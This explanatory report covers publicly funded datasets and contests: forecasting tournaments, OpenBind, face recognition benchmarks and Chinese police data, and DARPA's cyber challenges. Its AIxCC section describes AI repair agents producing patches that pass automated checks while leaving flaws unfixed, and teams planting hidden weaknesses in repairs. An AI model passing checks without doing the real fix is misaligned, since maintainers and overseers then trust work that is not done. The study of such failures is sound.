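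### Forecasting tournaments

Companies also had little reason to publish large numbers of scored forecasts about foreign politics. In tournaments from 2011 to 2015, IARPA's Aggregative Contingent Estimation program paid five teams to forecast the answers to about 500 questions, such as whether a leader would lose office or two countries would sign a treaty by a given date. Forecasters could update their probabilities daily until each question closed.

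The program used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance, the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)², or 0.08, if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

The score rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports f. The expected score is

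2[p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²]

The derivative of the expected score with respect to f is 4(f − p), which is zero only when f equals p, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse. The test is also unusually hard to cheat on, because the answers do not exist yet and so cannot be leaked.

The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won easily. It recruited thousands of volunteers, identified the most accurate, put them in teams and gave their forecasts more weight. Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015) reports that it beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams, and later ran a program on combining human and machine forecasting and two open contests with prize funds of $200,000 and $250,000. The Good Judgment Project's data is public, so researchers can use it to test new ways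 of combining forecasts.

AI forecasters have roughly caught up with skilled people. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals' team led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, professionals had led by 20 points.

IARPA probably deserves little direct credit for that improvement. The AI systems rely on general language models, which companies built for other reasons, and 500 old questions are a tiny amount of training data. The program's clearer contribution was to show how to measure forecasting and how well good human forecasters can do. Commercial prediction markets now also produce many questions and probabilities, so a new public question set would add most on subjects that few people want to bet on.

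### The Genesis Mission and OpenBind

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. Under the order, the Department of Energy was to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data on one platform, where researchers could train models and use AI agents to help run experiments. The department was also to propose at least 20 challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and more than $320 million for early projects.

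The order's stated aims are faster discovery, national security and energy dominance. Its safeguards are mainly about security. It calls for vetting users, protecting trade secrets and following the rules on classified information and exports, which makes the platform more restricted than the Protein Data Bank. How much the platform adds to what companies would have funded themselves will depend on the data. Measurements from a fusion reactor or a nuclear laboratory have no commercial substitute, but the companies that signed up could have paid for their own computing and for much of the work on new materials.

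Britain's OpenBind is smaller and more open. It collects structures of proteins with drug-like molecules attached, and measurements of how tightly the molecules bind. CASP's organisers had identified this as an area where AI often falls short of experiments. Health Tech World's *UK launches £8m project to build largest drug-protein interaction dataset* reports up to £8 million in initial government funding and a target of more than 500,000 structures and measurements in five years. The University of Oxford says 25,000 were available before the project.

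The consortium works at Diamond Light Source, a national laboratory in Oxfordshire whose X-ray beams can show where a molecule sits on a protein. According to Instruct-ERIC's *OpenBind's First Public Release* (2026), the first dataset, released in May, contained 925 binding events from 699 compounds, with binding strengths for 601 of them. Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind's first data and model release marks a milestone* says that researchers anywhere can use the data and a model trained on it for free.

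OpenBind is far from its target of 500,000 structures. Labmate Online's *OpenBind releases first open AI-ready dataset to accelerate drug discovery* reports 800 measurements in seven months, or about 114 a month. At that pace, five years would yield fewer than 7,000. Reaching 500,000 in that time would take more than 8,000 a month, about 70 times as many. The pace should rise, since the early months went partly into building the automated equipment, but the target still looks very ambitious. So does the budget, since £8 million for 500,000 structures is £16 each.

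OpenBind's stated aim is better medicines, but its first release is also relevant to defense against viruses because it covers proteases, enzymes that many viruses need to reproduce. Rosetta Commons' *OpenBind releases initial structure and affinity dataset for structure-based machine learning* (2026) traces the work to an earlier project on antiviral drugs. Drug companies have little incentive to develop treatments for a virus that has not yet caused an outbreak, so public data in this area may be especially likely to support research that would not otherwise happen.

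### General capability and hazardous biology

Babel's recordings went into general speech models. Better speech recognition lets a Zulu speaker dictate a message, but it also makes it easier for a government to search private calls. Searching calls was the program's purpose, so whether Babel counts as protective depends on who uses the technology.

The effect on general capability seems small so far. Babel provided a tiny fraction of the speech in later models, and AlphaFold 2 predicts proteins but cannot write software or plan. General systems can still benefit from public data by looking it up. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether general AI agents that write code could predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, but their accuracy dropped sharply when they could not. A public database therefore adds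 to what a general agent can do in biology even if no company trains a model on it.

Hazardous biology is a more serious worry. A model that predicts which molecules bind to a protein can help a chemist block a viral enzyme, but it can also help someone find a molecule that disables an enzyme people need to live. An attacker would still have to make the substance and deliver it. But developing a drug also takes many further steps, including years of trials, so faster prediction does not automatically favour the defender.

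A sponsor can reduce the danger through its choice of data. Viral proteases are a relatively good choice, since a molecule that blocks them is more useful for treating an infection than for causing one. As OpenBind grows towards 500,000 structures, it will probably need to cover many human proteins, where the balance between benefit and harm is less clear. Agencies can also withhold the most hazardous biological data, but they have to decide before release, because they cannot recall a dataset once people have copied it.

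## Government data and the growth of face recognition

States hold more photographs of faces than all but a few companies, because they issue passports, photograph people they arrest and run street cameras. The United States and China have both used such images to advance face recognition. American agencies published some photographs for researchers and kept others back to test companies' software. Chinese police forces hired companies to analyse surveillance video, which probably helped those companies improve their other products too.

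### Two kinds of error

Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a chosen threshold. In one-to-one verification, it checks whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. In one-to-many identification, it searches a collection of photographs, called a gallery, for one face.

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of one person that it wrongly rejects. Suppose an airport tests a gate on 1,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and 10,000 pairs of different people. At one threshold, the gate rejects 20 of the same-person pairs and accepts ten of the different-person pairs, so its false non-match rate is 2% and its false match rate is 0.1%. At a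 stricter threshold, it rejects 50 same-person pairs and accepts one different-person pair, so the rates are 5% and 0.01%. A company can improve either rate just by moving the threshold, so testers usually fix the false match rate and compare systems by their false non-match rates.

Searches need a much lower false match rate. Suppose police search a gallery of N people for someone who is not in it, and the false match rate for each comparison is p. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

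1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If the police search a gallery of a million people with a false match rate of one in 100,000, they should expect about ten false matches. To keep the chance of any false match to 1%, they would need a rate of about one in 100 million.

### From FERET to the vendor tests

The Face Recognition Technology program, or FERET, ran from 1993 to 1998 and cost more than $6.5 million. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)*, the Defense Department's counterdrug technology office sponsored the program to get software that would help security, intelligence and law enforcement staff.

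Before FERET, researchers often reported recognising more than 95% of faces, but usually on collections of fewer than 50 people. FERET's organisers, working independently of the software developers, collected 14,126 images of 1,199 people. They photographed some people again more than two years later, which let researchers study how recognition worsens as a face changes.

The FERET tests became steadily harder. The gallery of known faces had 316 people in August 1994 and 817 in March 1995. In September 1996 each system compared 3,323 images with 3,816 others, about 12.7 million comparisons in all. The organisers gave separate results for photographs taken on the same day, on different days, more than a year apart and under different lighting. The first test also measured the effect of turning the head, but FERET mainly rewarded recognition of frontal photographs taken in fairly controlled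 conditions, such as passport photographs and mugshots. Five organisations took part without FERET funding, and more than 100 outside groups later received part of the database.

A series of Face Recognition Vendor Tests for commercial products followed from 2000. Fiscus and Chen describe the current version, in which companies can submit software at any time and NIST runs it on photographs that it never releases. NIST doesn't fund the entrants, but a good result helps them sell to police forces, border agencies and banks. By August 2020, 150 organisations had entered 221 algorithms in the one-to-one test, according to Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*. Seven of the top ten came from China.

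NIST reports that the best false non-match rate, at a fixed false match rate of 0.1%, fell from 79% in 1993 to 54% in 1997, 20% in 2002 and 1% in 2006. Some of this improvement came from the photographs, which were much sharper in 2006 than in FERET. In NIST's one-to-many tests, the best system failed in about 4% of searches in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018.

The later improvement came mainly from deep neural networks, which needed far more faces than FERET had collected. In 2014, Facebook trained a leading system on about four million photographs of its users. The public tests probably measured progress in this period more than they caused it, but they helped buyers choose and gave unknown companies a way to prove themselves. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) describes how TrueSight Laboratories, a "mystery" American developer,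 rose up the one-to-many rankings soon after its first one-to-one test.

The best systems are now close in accuracy. Gaps between vendors narrowed again in August 2026, according to Singal's *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (2026). In the same round, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised first place in most of the one-to-many tests, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. It also reported more than 40% fewer errors on border photographs than its 2025 entry made. In October, NIST began requiring new entrants to reach a minimum one-to-one accuracy before joining the one-to-many test, as Singal (2026) reports in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*.

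When error rates are this low, flaws in the test start to matter. NIST (2021) described a correction for unsuitable images, including tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the intended person. The correction lowered the measured miss rate of every algorithm.

### Faces at any angle

IARPA wanted software that could recognise people in its analysts' large collections of video and casual photography, in which people look away, stand in shadow or have aged since their last photograph. IARPA's *Janus* describes a program to do this by combining all the available images of a person instead of picking the best one. The program ran from 2014 to 2018.

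Earlier benchmarks had made face recognition seem nearly solved. *Pushing the Frontiers of Unconstrained Face Detection and Recognition* (Klare, Klein and colleagues, 2015) traces this to how researchers had collected the images. The best-known benchmark, Labeled Faces in the Wild, used photographs from the web, but its creators included only faces that a standard program had detected, and that program mostly detected people looking towards the camera.

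The first Janus benchmark, IJB-A, contained 5,712 images and 2,085 videos of 500 people, chosen from every inhabited continent. Online workers marked the faces by hand. Klare and colleagues used it to test a government system designed for difficult photographs, which they considered competitive with the best published systems. At a 1% false match rate, the government system had a false non-match rate of 59% on IJB-A, compared with about 1% for leading systems on the older web photographs. In one-to-many searches with a 1% false alarm rate, it missed 95% of the people it should have found. IJB-A was also harder because it compared different people only if they had the same gender and similar skin colour, but the difference in error rates is so large that the angles and lighting must explain much of it.

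Researchers improved quickly on the new task, and by 2018 published systems had cut the false non-match rate on IJB-A to below 5% at the same setting. IARPA had funded some of the researchers as well as providing the data, so it probably deserves more of the credit for this gain than NIST does for the gains on mugshots. But IARPA had little control over who benefited. In 2017 NIST ran a prize contest for IARPA that drew 41 algorithms from 16 developers. Route Fifty's *Facial recognition improving 'at breakneck speeds'* (2017) reports that one winner was Yitu, a Chinese company whose technology is used in public safety. Two years later the US government put Yitu on a trade blacklist over the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

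The public leaderboard for IJB-A was less successful than the dataset. Fiscus and Chen write that most groups using the images never sent their results to NIST, so the rankings did not reflect the best systems. Research groups around the world already had copies of IJB-A and its two larger successors when NIST stopped distributing them in March 2023.

### Unequal errors

A single accuracy score can hide large differences between groups of people. Suppose a system's false match rate is 0.01% for nine-tenths of the comparisons in a test and 0.1% for the other tenth, which involve a minority group. The average is

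0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.1% = 0.019%

The system would look accurate in a ranking, even though its false match rate is ten times as high for the minority. A false match could let a stranger unlock someone's phone or make an innocent person a suspect in a police search.

In December 2019 NIST published separate results by sex, age, and race or country of birth for 189 algorithms, tested on about 18 million photographs. Many had false match rates 10 to 100 times higher for some groups than for others. Among American algorithms, the rates were often highest for Asian, Black and Native American faces. Algorithms developed in Asia had a much smaller gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs contributed to the differences. Some of the most accurate algorithms had only small differences between groups, so companies could not easily argue that the problem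 was unavoidable.

Vendors soon began to advertise their results by group. In August 2020 Rank One, an American company led by Brendan Klare, the lead author on IJB-A, judged algorithms by the group on which they performed worst. IDEMIA's 2026 announcement lists a "top tier" result for fairness in false positives next to its accuracy rankings. NIST's tests were one cause of this change. Another was a widely publicized 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial programs for guessing a person's gender made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. But NIST's tests covered face recognition itself and most of its main suppliers, and any company could submit a better algorithm later.

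Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that differences in accuracy between demographic groups remained in September 2026, nearly seven years after NIST published its report on them. A company can still lead a ranking on average accuracy while doing worse on some groups, so its incentive to fix the problem depends on whether buyers look at each group's scores.

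### Police data in China

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman studied whether Chinese companies that gained access to police data later produced more software. They identified 7,837 face recognition companies and matched them with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They measured output by counting the new programs and major upgrades that each company registered with the government, and used a neural network to sort this software by intended customer, based on its descriptions.

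Comparing companies that had police contracts with those that had none would be misleading, because a contract also brings money, prestige and connections. The economists therefore looked only at the 919 companies whose first government contract came from a public security agency, such as a local police department. They called a contract data-rich if the area had an above-median number of new high-resolution cameras per resident at the time, and data-scarce otherwise. By this definition, 387 companies started with a data-rich contract and 532 with a data-scarce one. Both groups had whatever advantages come with any police contract, so the economists could estimate the effect of the extra data as

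growth after a data-rich contract − growth after a data-scarce contract

They also adjusted for each company's usual output and for trends that affected the whole industry.

| Additional products after three years | Data-scarce contract | Data-rich contract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government software | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

*Increase since shortly before the first contract, calculated from the coefficients in Beraja and colleagues.*

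The extra 1.9 commercial products (95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9) amount to 20% of what the companies had produced before their contracts. The economists attribute the increase to companies using the same data, or an algorithm trained on it, for several customers. Software that tracks a suspect from one street camera to the next could also track a shopper around a store. Serving the police takes engineers away from commercial work, but on these figures the benefit of the data outweighed that loss.

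The companies with data-rich contracts may have been better to begin with. They were older on average, had more capital ($35 million against $20 million) and had already produced more software. However, the two groups were growing at similar rates before their contracts, and the result held when the economists allowed for age, funding and earlier output. Their second argument against selection is weaker. They compared police contracts with contracts from bodies such as banks and schools, and found a similar effect. They argue that selection is unlikely to explain both results because it often runs in opposite directions in the two comparisons. In a footnote, they cite figures showing that data-rich police suppliers had less capital than data-scarce ones. But those figures come from the 2020 version of the paper and contradict the table in the published version, which shows that the data-rich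 companies had more capital in both comparisons.

Areas with many cameras might offer companies something besides data, such as richer customers or more powerful officials. The effect remained, however, when the economists controlled for local income and the value and content of each contract, and when they left out Beijing, Shanghai and companies' home provinces. In the earlier version, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2020) also found that data-rich contracts attracted more bidders and somewhat lower bids, as expected if companies valued the data, though the evidence on bids was statistically weak.

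The study has no direct measure of the data a company received. It uses cameras per resident as a rough guide, and nobody checked which images the company used for training. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage*, Yang calls the spread of algorithms from government to commercial products "our speculation". The measure of output is also rough, because it counts products regardless of their accuracy, and the neural network identified the intended customer correctly only about 72% of the time. Random errors in classifying products would tend to hide an effect, so they are unlikely to have created this one.

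The study is good evidence that police data helped the companies that received it, but weaker evidence that it helped China's industry as a whole. Those companies may have grown partly by taking business from companies without contracts, and privileged access to data could discourage new competitors. FERET avoided this problem by sharing its photographs widely, but this left no similar group of companies without access, so economists cannot measure its effect in the same way.

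### Did both countries steer AI towards surveillance?

The government sponsors of FERET and Janus wanted software to identify people for the police and intelligence agencies. FERET began with frontal photographs, which can also serve people who choose to unlock a phone or pass through a gate with their face. Janus extended the work to faces at any angle and in poor light. A system that can recognize these is most useful for identifying people who have not agreed to it, and Klare and colleagues mention watch lists as a use. As with other widely used face datasets, the sponsors' needs influenced what researchers everywhere tried to improve.

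Defenders of public testing can reply that companies such as Facebook would have developed accurate face recognition anyway, and that without NIST, police forces would have bought it with little idea of how often it was wrong or for whom. This is a strong argument, and the 2019 results support it. China's police contracts gave companies data but produced no comparable public record of their mistakes, and several Chinese companies relied on NIST's rankings to show how good their systems were.

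But exposing errors helps only with the harm that errors cause. More accurate software also makes it easier for a government to identify protesters. In *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*, Laursen describes a later study in which Beraja and colleagues found that less unrest followed when Chinese police bought more face recognition technology. They also found that the suppliers registered more software and exported more. If these findings are right, the same purchases led to both the commercial benefits and the political repression.

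Yang told Harvard Magazine that the economic cost of withholding data from AI companies gets too little attention in Western debate. That cost may be real, but people filmed on the street have no say in whether a company trains on their faces, and a count of new products doesn't measure what they lose.

### Paying for a substitute

Funders could support technology that keeps the benefits of cameras without allowing mass identification. CSET's *RFI Response* (2022), a submission to the White House from a Georgetown University research centre, proposed that NSF and DARPA fund privacy-preserving computer vision as an alternative to automated facial surveillance. The aim was to support law enforcement without violating people's privacy, and to offer other countries an option besides Chinese surveillance systems.

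CSET named two techniques, differential privacy and homomorphic encryption. Differential privacy adds random noise to a result so that nobody can tell with confidence whether any one person's data contributed to it. For example, a station could count 412 people on a platform, add a small random number and report 409. This is accurate enough for managing crowds but hides whether a particular passenger was there. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, so a company could analyse video without being able to watch it.

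These techniques can replace face recognition only for some purposes. A noisy count does not help police find a suspect. Encryption does not necessarily prevent identification, because police could run an encrypted search against a watch list and still learn who was on the street. An agency that wanted a real substitute would have to decide what information the system must never reveal, then score each system on whether it keeps that information private. NIST would be well placed to do the scoring. It could run the best face recognition software on each system's output and deduct points whenever the software identified someone.

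It is unclear whether the proposal brought any new money to computer vision. In July 2022 NIST and NSF joined British agencies in opening a prize contest for privacy technology, but its tasks were detecting financial crime and forecasting pandemics. The US and British governments had announced the contest in December 2021, three months before CSET made its submission.

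## Cyber challenges scored to favour defence

In face recognition, public agencies mostly scored accuracy and left buyers to decide how to use the software. In computer security, DARPA has tried to design scoring that favours defence. Attackers and defenders both look for vulnerabilities, flaws that let an outsider make a program misbehave. An attacker then exploits the flaw, while a defender writes a patch, a change to the code that removes it. A contest that rewards only finding flaws helps both sides, but a sponsor can favour defence by rewarding patches more than discoveries.

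### A tournament of attack and defence

DARPA's first attempt, the Cyber Grand Challenge, ran from 2014 to 2016. Teams built "cyber reasoning systems", which find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, in Las Vegas in August 2016, seven systems defended their own copies of specially written programs and attacked their rivals' copies. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won. DARPA (2016) awarded $2 million, $1 million and $750,000 to the top three teams. Mike Walker, who managed the program, hoped automation would eventually "give the defense a chance at a fair fight".

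Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how they designed the scoring. For each program,

score = availability × security × evaluation

A team's availability score fell from 1 towards 0 if its repaired program ran slowly or no longer worked properly. The security score depended on whether the program withstood attacks, and the evaluation score rewarded the team for proving that flaws existed.

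In the qualifying round, this rule favoured defence. A system that repaired a program perfectly and proved the flaw scored 1 × 2 × 2, or 4. One that made the same repair without proving the flaw scored 2, and one that only proved the flaw scored nothing, because its security score was zero.

The scoring rule for the final removed most of this advantage, since the security score could no longer fall below 1. Price and colleagues give the example of a system facing a single rival that does nothing. The system scores 4 if it attacks and 2 if it doesn't, whether or not it makes repairs.

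A team also scored zero for a program in the round when it installed a repaired version, to imitate the downtime of a real service. Suppose a program stays in play for ten rounds and a team only defends. If the team repairs it perfectly at the start, it scores zero once and 2 in each of the other nine rounds, or 18 in total. If it leaves the program alone, it scores 20, minus one point for each round in which a rival breaks in. The repair raises the team's score only if rivals would otherwise have broken in during at least three rounds. In the final, the systems proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 sets of programs, so many early repairs lost points.

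Competition between the teams also made repairs less trustworthy. Several teams hid deliberate weaknesses in their repaired programs in case a rival copied them. This tactic made sense in the tournament, but nobody would want such a repair in real software.

### Paying for repairs

In the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025, the competing systems no longer attacked each other. DARPA organised it with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. The systems looked for flaws in real open-source software, including the file-transfer program curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers had planted flaws in copies of the code, writing most of them by hand and modelling them on old flaws, so that language models could not have memorised them.

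The contest also required less offensive work in 2025 than in 2016. In the 2016 final, a proof of a vulnerability had to show that an attacker could take control of a program or steal secret data. In 2025, it only had to make the program fail in a way the organisers could reproduce.

Seven of the 42 competing teams reached the final in August 2025. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the New York company that came second, each finalist received $2 million to improve its system in the year before the final. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by organisers and competitors, reports that the systems ran for about 143 hours with no human help, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for commercial language models. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

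The contest's scoring guide, AIxCC (2025), sets out four ways to earn points:

- **Demonstrating a flaw** earned 1 to 2 points.
- **Repairing a flaw** earned 3 to 6 points.
- **Judging a warning** from another security tool as genuine or false earned 0.5 to 1 point.
- **Linking** a proof, a repair and a warning that concerned the same flaw earned up to 7 points. A wrong link cost as much as a correct one would have earned.

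The first three lost value steadily over a challenge, and were worth half as much by the end. A system that only demonstrated a flaw earned 2 points if it did so at once. Repairing the flaw at once earned another 6, and linking the demonstration to the repair added half of their combined 8 points, for a total of 12. A repair without a demonstration could earn 6, so a team could in principle score without ever making a program fail.

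A repair counted only if the program still passed tests of its normal functions and the repair stopped every known proof of the flaw, including those submitted by rival teams. The rivals' proofs therefore served as a held-out test set. The guide also prohibited repairs that only hid a problem.

### One team's score

Theori, a company with researchers in the United States and South Korea, finished third. The award slides by DARPA's program manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, give its points for proofs, repairs, judgements and links:

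58.12 + 110.34 + 4.97 + 53.57 = 227.00

The organisers then reduced the score for inaccuracy. If a share r of a team's submissions on a challenge were accurate, they multiplied its points for that challenge by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

Overall, 44.44% of Theori's submissions were accurate, which would give a multiplier of about 0.905 and a score of about 205. Its actual score was 210.68, because the organisers applied the multiplier to each challenge separately. Theori's wrong repairs came mostly in bursts on one or two challenges, so it kept nearly all its points on the rest. Without the 16.32-point reduction, Theori would have scored 227, finished second and won another $1.5 million. Trail of Bits, which took second place instead, had 219.99 points before its own reduction and 219.35 after it.

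For most teams, however, the penalty was mild. A team that was wrong half the time on a challenge lost only about 6% of its points. Suppose a team has ten accurate submissions worth 40 points and then submits ten guessed repairs, of which nine fail and one earns 3 points. Its accuracy falls to 55% and its multiplier to 0.959, but its score still rises from 40 to 41.2 (43 × 0.959). The people who maintain real software would have to read nine useless repairs to get one good one. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *OSS-CRS* that curl stopped paying for reports of flaws after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. A harsher penalty would have suited such projects better.

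Team Atlanta would have won on demonstrated flaws alone, but the extra points for repairs changed the order of the teams below it.

| Team | Points for demonstrating flaws | Points for repairs | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 171.1 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 101.2 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 58.1 | 110.3 | 210.7 |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 153.7 |
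| Shellphish | 47.9 | 54.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.4 | 14.2 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 9.6 |

*Results of the AI Cyber Challenge final, from Carney. The first two columns are before the reduction for inaccuracy.*

42-b3yond-6ug came sixth because a bug in its software kept it from submitting most of its repairs. If DARPA had counted only demonstrated flaws, the team would have come second and Trail of Bits fifth.

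### Counting the flaws

Carney's slides give a total of 70 planted flaws, of which the teams together found 54 (77%) and repaired 43 (61%). DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives 86% (54/63) and 68% (43/63) for the same work. According to an editor's note, the organisers had recounted the planted flaws and counted only 63. One sentence in the release wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams had found, which would be about 80% (43/54). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%.

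Zhang and colleagues also count 63 planted flaws, but they report that the teams found 25 flaws nobody had planted and repaired 12 of them. DARPA reported 18 found and 11 repaired, probably because it announced its figures before specialists had finished checking the discoveries. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* counts 27 after those checks, but adds that some were not security problems. For instance, one project warns users to expect errors when it processes documents, so it does not treat an ordinary error as a vulnerability.

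DARPA also reported an average cost of about $152 per task. Carney's slides show that a task here means any successful proof, repair, judgement or link, and that the teams spent about $359,000 in total. At $152 each, that total covers roughly 2,400 successes, far more than the number of flaws, so the count probably includes many duplicates. One team's system produced over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. The teams together spent about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one of them repaired. That overstates what one team would pay, because seven teams were doing the same work, but it is a better guide to what the contest achieved for the money.

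### Easy flaws and wrong repairs

To judge how hard the planted flaws were, Zhang and colleagues tried standard tools on them. They first used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it fails. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in programs written in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs.

For repairs, the researchers used two AI agents running a 2025 model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Code, a general coding product, repaired 33 flaws, and a simple agent specialised in security repaired 31. These tests were easier than the contest because the researchers told the tools where to look and gave the repair agents a working proof of each flaw. Still, the results suggest that a system that reliably applied standard methods throughout the final would have finished in the top three.

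Few of the systems were that reliable. The Trail of Bits and Theori systems stopped working partway through the final, and Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two South Korean universities, built most of its lead after that. Team Atlanta writes that its entry was nearly ruined by one line of code, which prevented the system from repairing any file with "fuzz" in its path. Hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organisers had been putting "ossfuzz" in project names.

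The contest therefore rewarded good engineering as much as new ideas. That may suit a sponsor who wants a usable tool, but it makes the scores a poor measure of how far AI had advanced. The teams did make some real progress, finding 22 flaws that fuzzing missed. Zhang and colleagues credit this mainly to language models, which could work out what kind of input a program expected.

Repairs were harder to judge than discoveries. Zhang and colleagues had two people review repairs that had passed every automatic check, and the reviewers found many of them wrong. Claude Code had passing repairs for 53 flaws, but none was correct for 20 of them. The other agent had passing repairs for 57 flaws, but none was correct for 26. Some of the wrong repairs stopped the program from failing but left the underlying mistake in place, or corrected it in one spot and missed others. Others changed what the program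 did, such as a repair to an image library that produced wrong colours along the edges of pictures.

The accuracy of the contest systems' repairs varied widely. About 84% of Team Atlanta's repairs and 79% of Trail of Bits' were accurate, compared with 32% of Theori's and 23% of Fuzzing Brain's. All of Shellphish's were accurate, perhaps partly because it filtered them strictly. The contest relied heavily on automatic checks, so a maintainer might also reject some of the 43 repairs that DARPA counted. Rewarding repairs more heavily encourages teams to produce them, but the sponsor gets the repairs it wants only if its tests can distinguish good ones from bad ones.

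### Repair still depends on finding flaws

To get good at repairing flaws, the teams also had to get good at finding them. Most of their systems first made the program fail, then changed the code until the failure stopped. Without such a failure, the teams had little evidence that a repair worked or was even needed.

Three teams attempted repairs without proofs, and Theori got three right by analysing the code without running it. Team Atlanta's system could do the same, but the team chose not to because it feared that wrong guesses would lower its accuracy. The scoring rule thus discouraged the approach that might have separated defence from attack most clearly. Even a repair without a proof can help an attacker, who can often learn where the flaw was by reading the change that removed it.

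DARPA also required the finalists to publish their systems. This lets volunteers use them for free, but an attacker can run the part that finds flaws without the part that repairs them. The scoring influenced the teams' work but could not control how other people used the results. Accepting a simple failure as proof of a flaw may have done more to limit the danger, because it gave teams no reason to develop a working attack.

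### Use after the contest

Few outsiders could use the systems at first. In March 2026, more than half a year after the final, Chin and colleagues called all seven "largely unusable" outside the teams that had built them. The systems depended on a cloud setup that the organisers had shut down, and Team Atlanta's needed more than 20 virtual machines. This seems slightly too harsh, because the same study shows that three teams had released standalone versions and a fourth had published a guide to running its system locally. In a later abstract, Han, Zhang and colleagues say "the majority" instead of all seven.

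Chin and colleagues, several of whom belonged to Team Atlanta, built a free framework called OSS-CRS to solve this problem. It lets the systems run on an ordinary machine with a fixed budget. When they moved Team Atlanta's system to it, they found ten new flaws, three of them serious, in eight projects. Diecks (2026) reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, took over the framework in April 2026.

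DARPA and ARPA-H had also set aside $1.4 million to get the technology into real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw. In further work described by Woeste, Fuzzing Brain's system found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers had already repaired 36 of the flaws. DARPA also became a customer in September 2026, when it chose Xint, a company owned by Theori, to check messaging apps used by the US military, according to Business Wire's *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (2026).

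These results are useful, but in most of these cases the teams ran their own systems. There is much less evidence that maintainers use the systems in their daily work, which was the original aim. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests include a category with a small budget, so that a volunteer could afford to run the winning system.

### Commercial models overtake the contest

In April 2026, eight months after the final, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. The program, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders secure important software before similar models became widely available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox,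 over ten times as many as it had found in a slightly earlier version with an older Claude model.

These numbers are not directly comparable with the contest's, because Glasswing covered far more software and Anthropic chose which results to publish. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and criticised the company for withholding details. But outside checks support at least part of Anthropic's account. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 apparently serious flaws in open-source software and found that about 91% were real and 62% were serious.

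Repairs lagged far behind reports. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had repaired 75, or 14%. Including less serious flaws, the Cloud Security Alliance counts 97 repairs for 1,596 reports, or 6%. These figures understate the eventual total because many of the reports were recent and some repairs probably went unnoticed. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

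This suggests that DARPA was right to value repairs more than discoveries. It also shows that writing a repair is only part of the work, because someone must also check that the report is genuine, make sure the repair does no harm, release it and persuade users to install it. Until users install it, attackers can still exploit the flaw, and Anthropic warns that models like Mythos make this quicker and cheaper. The contest tested only the beginning of this process. In August 2026 the US government was planning a program called Gold Eagle to coordinate the handling of flaws found by AI. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that the program's promises were exaggerated, but that it could help organisations decide what to repair first.

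### Would companies have got there anyway?

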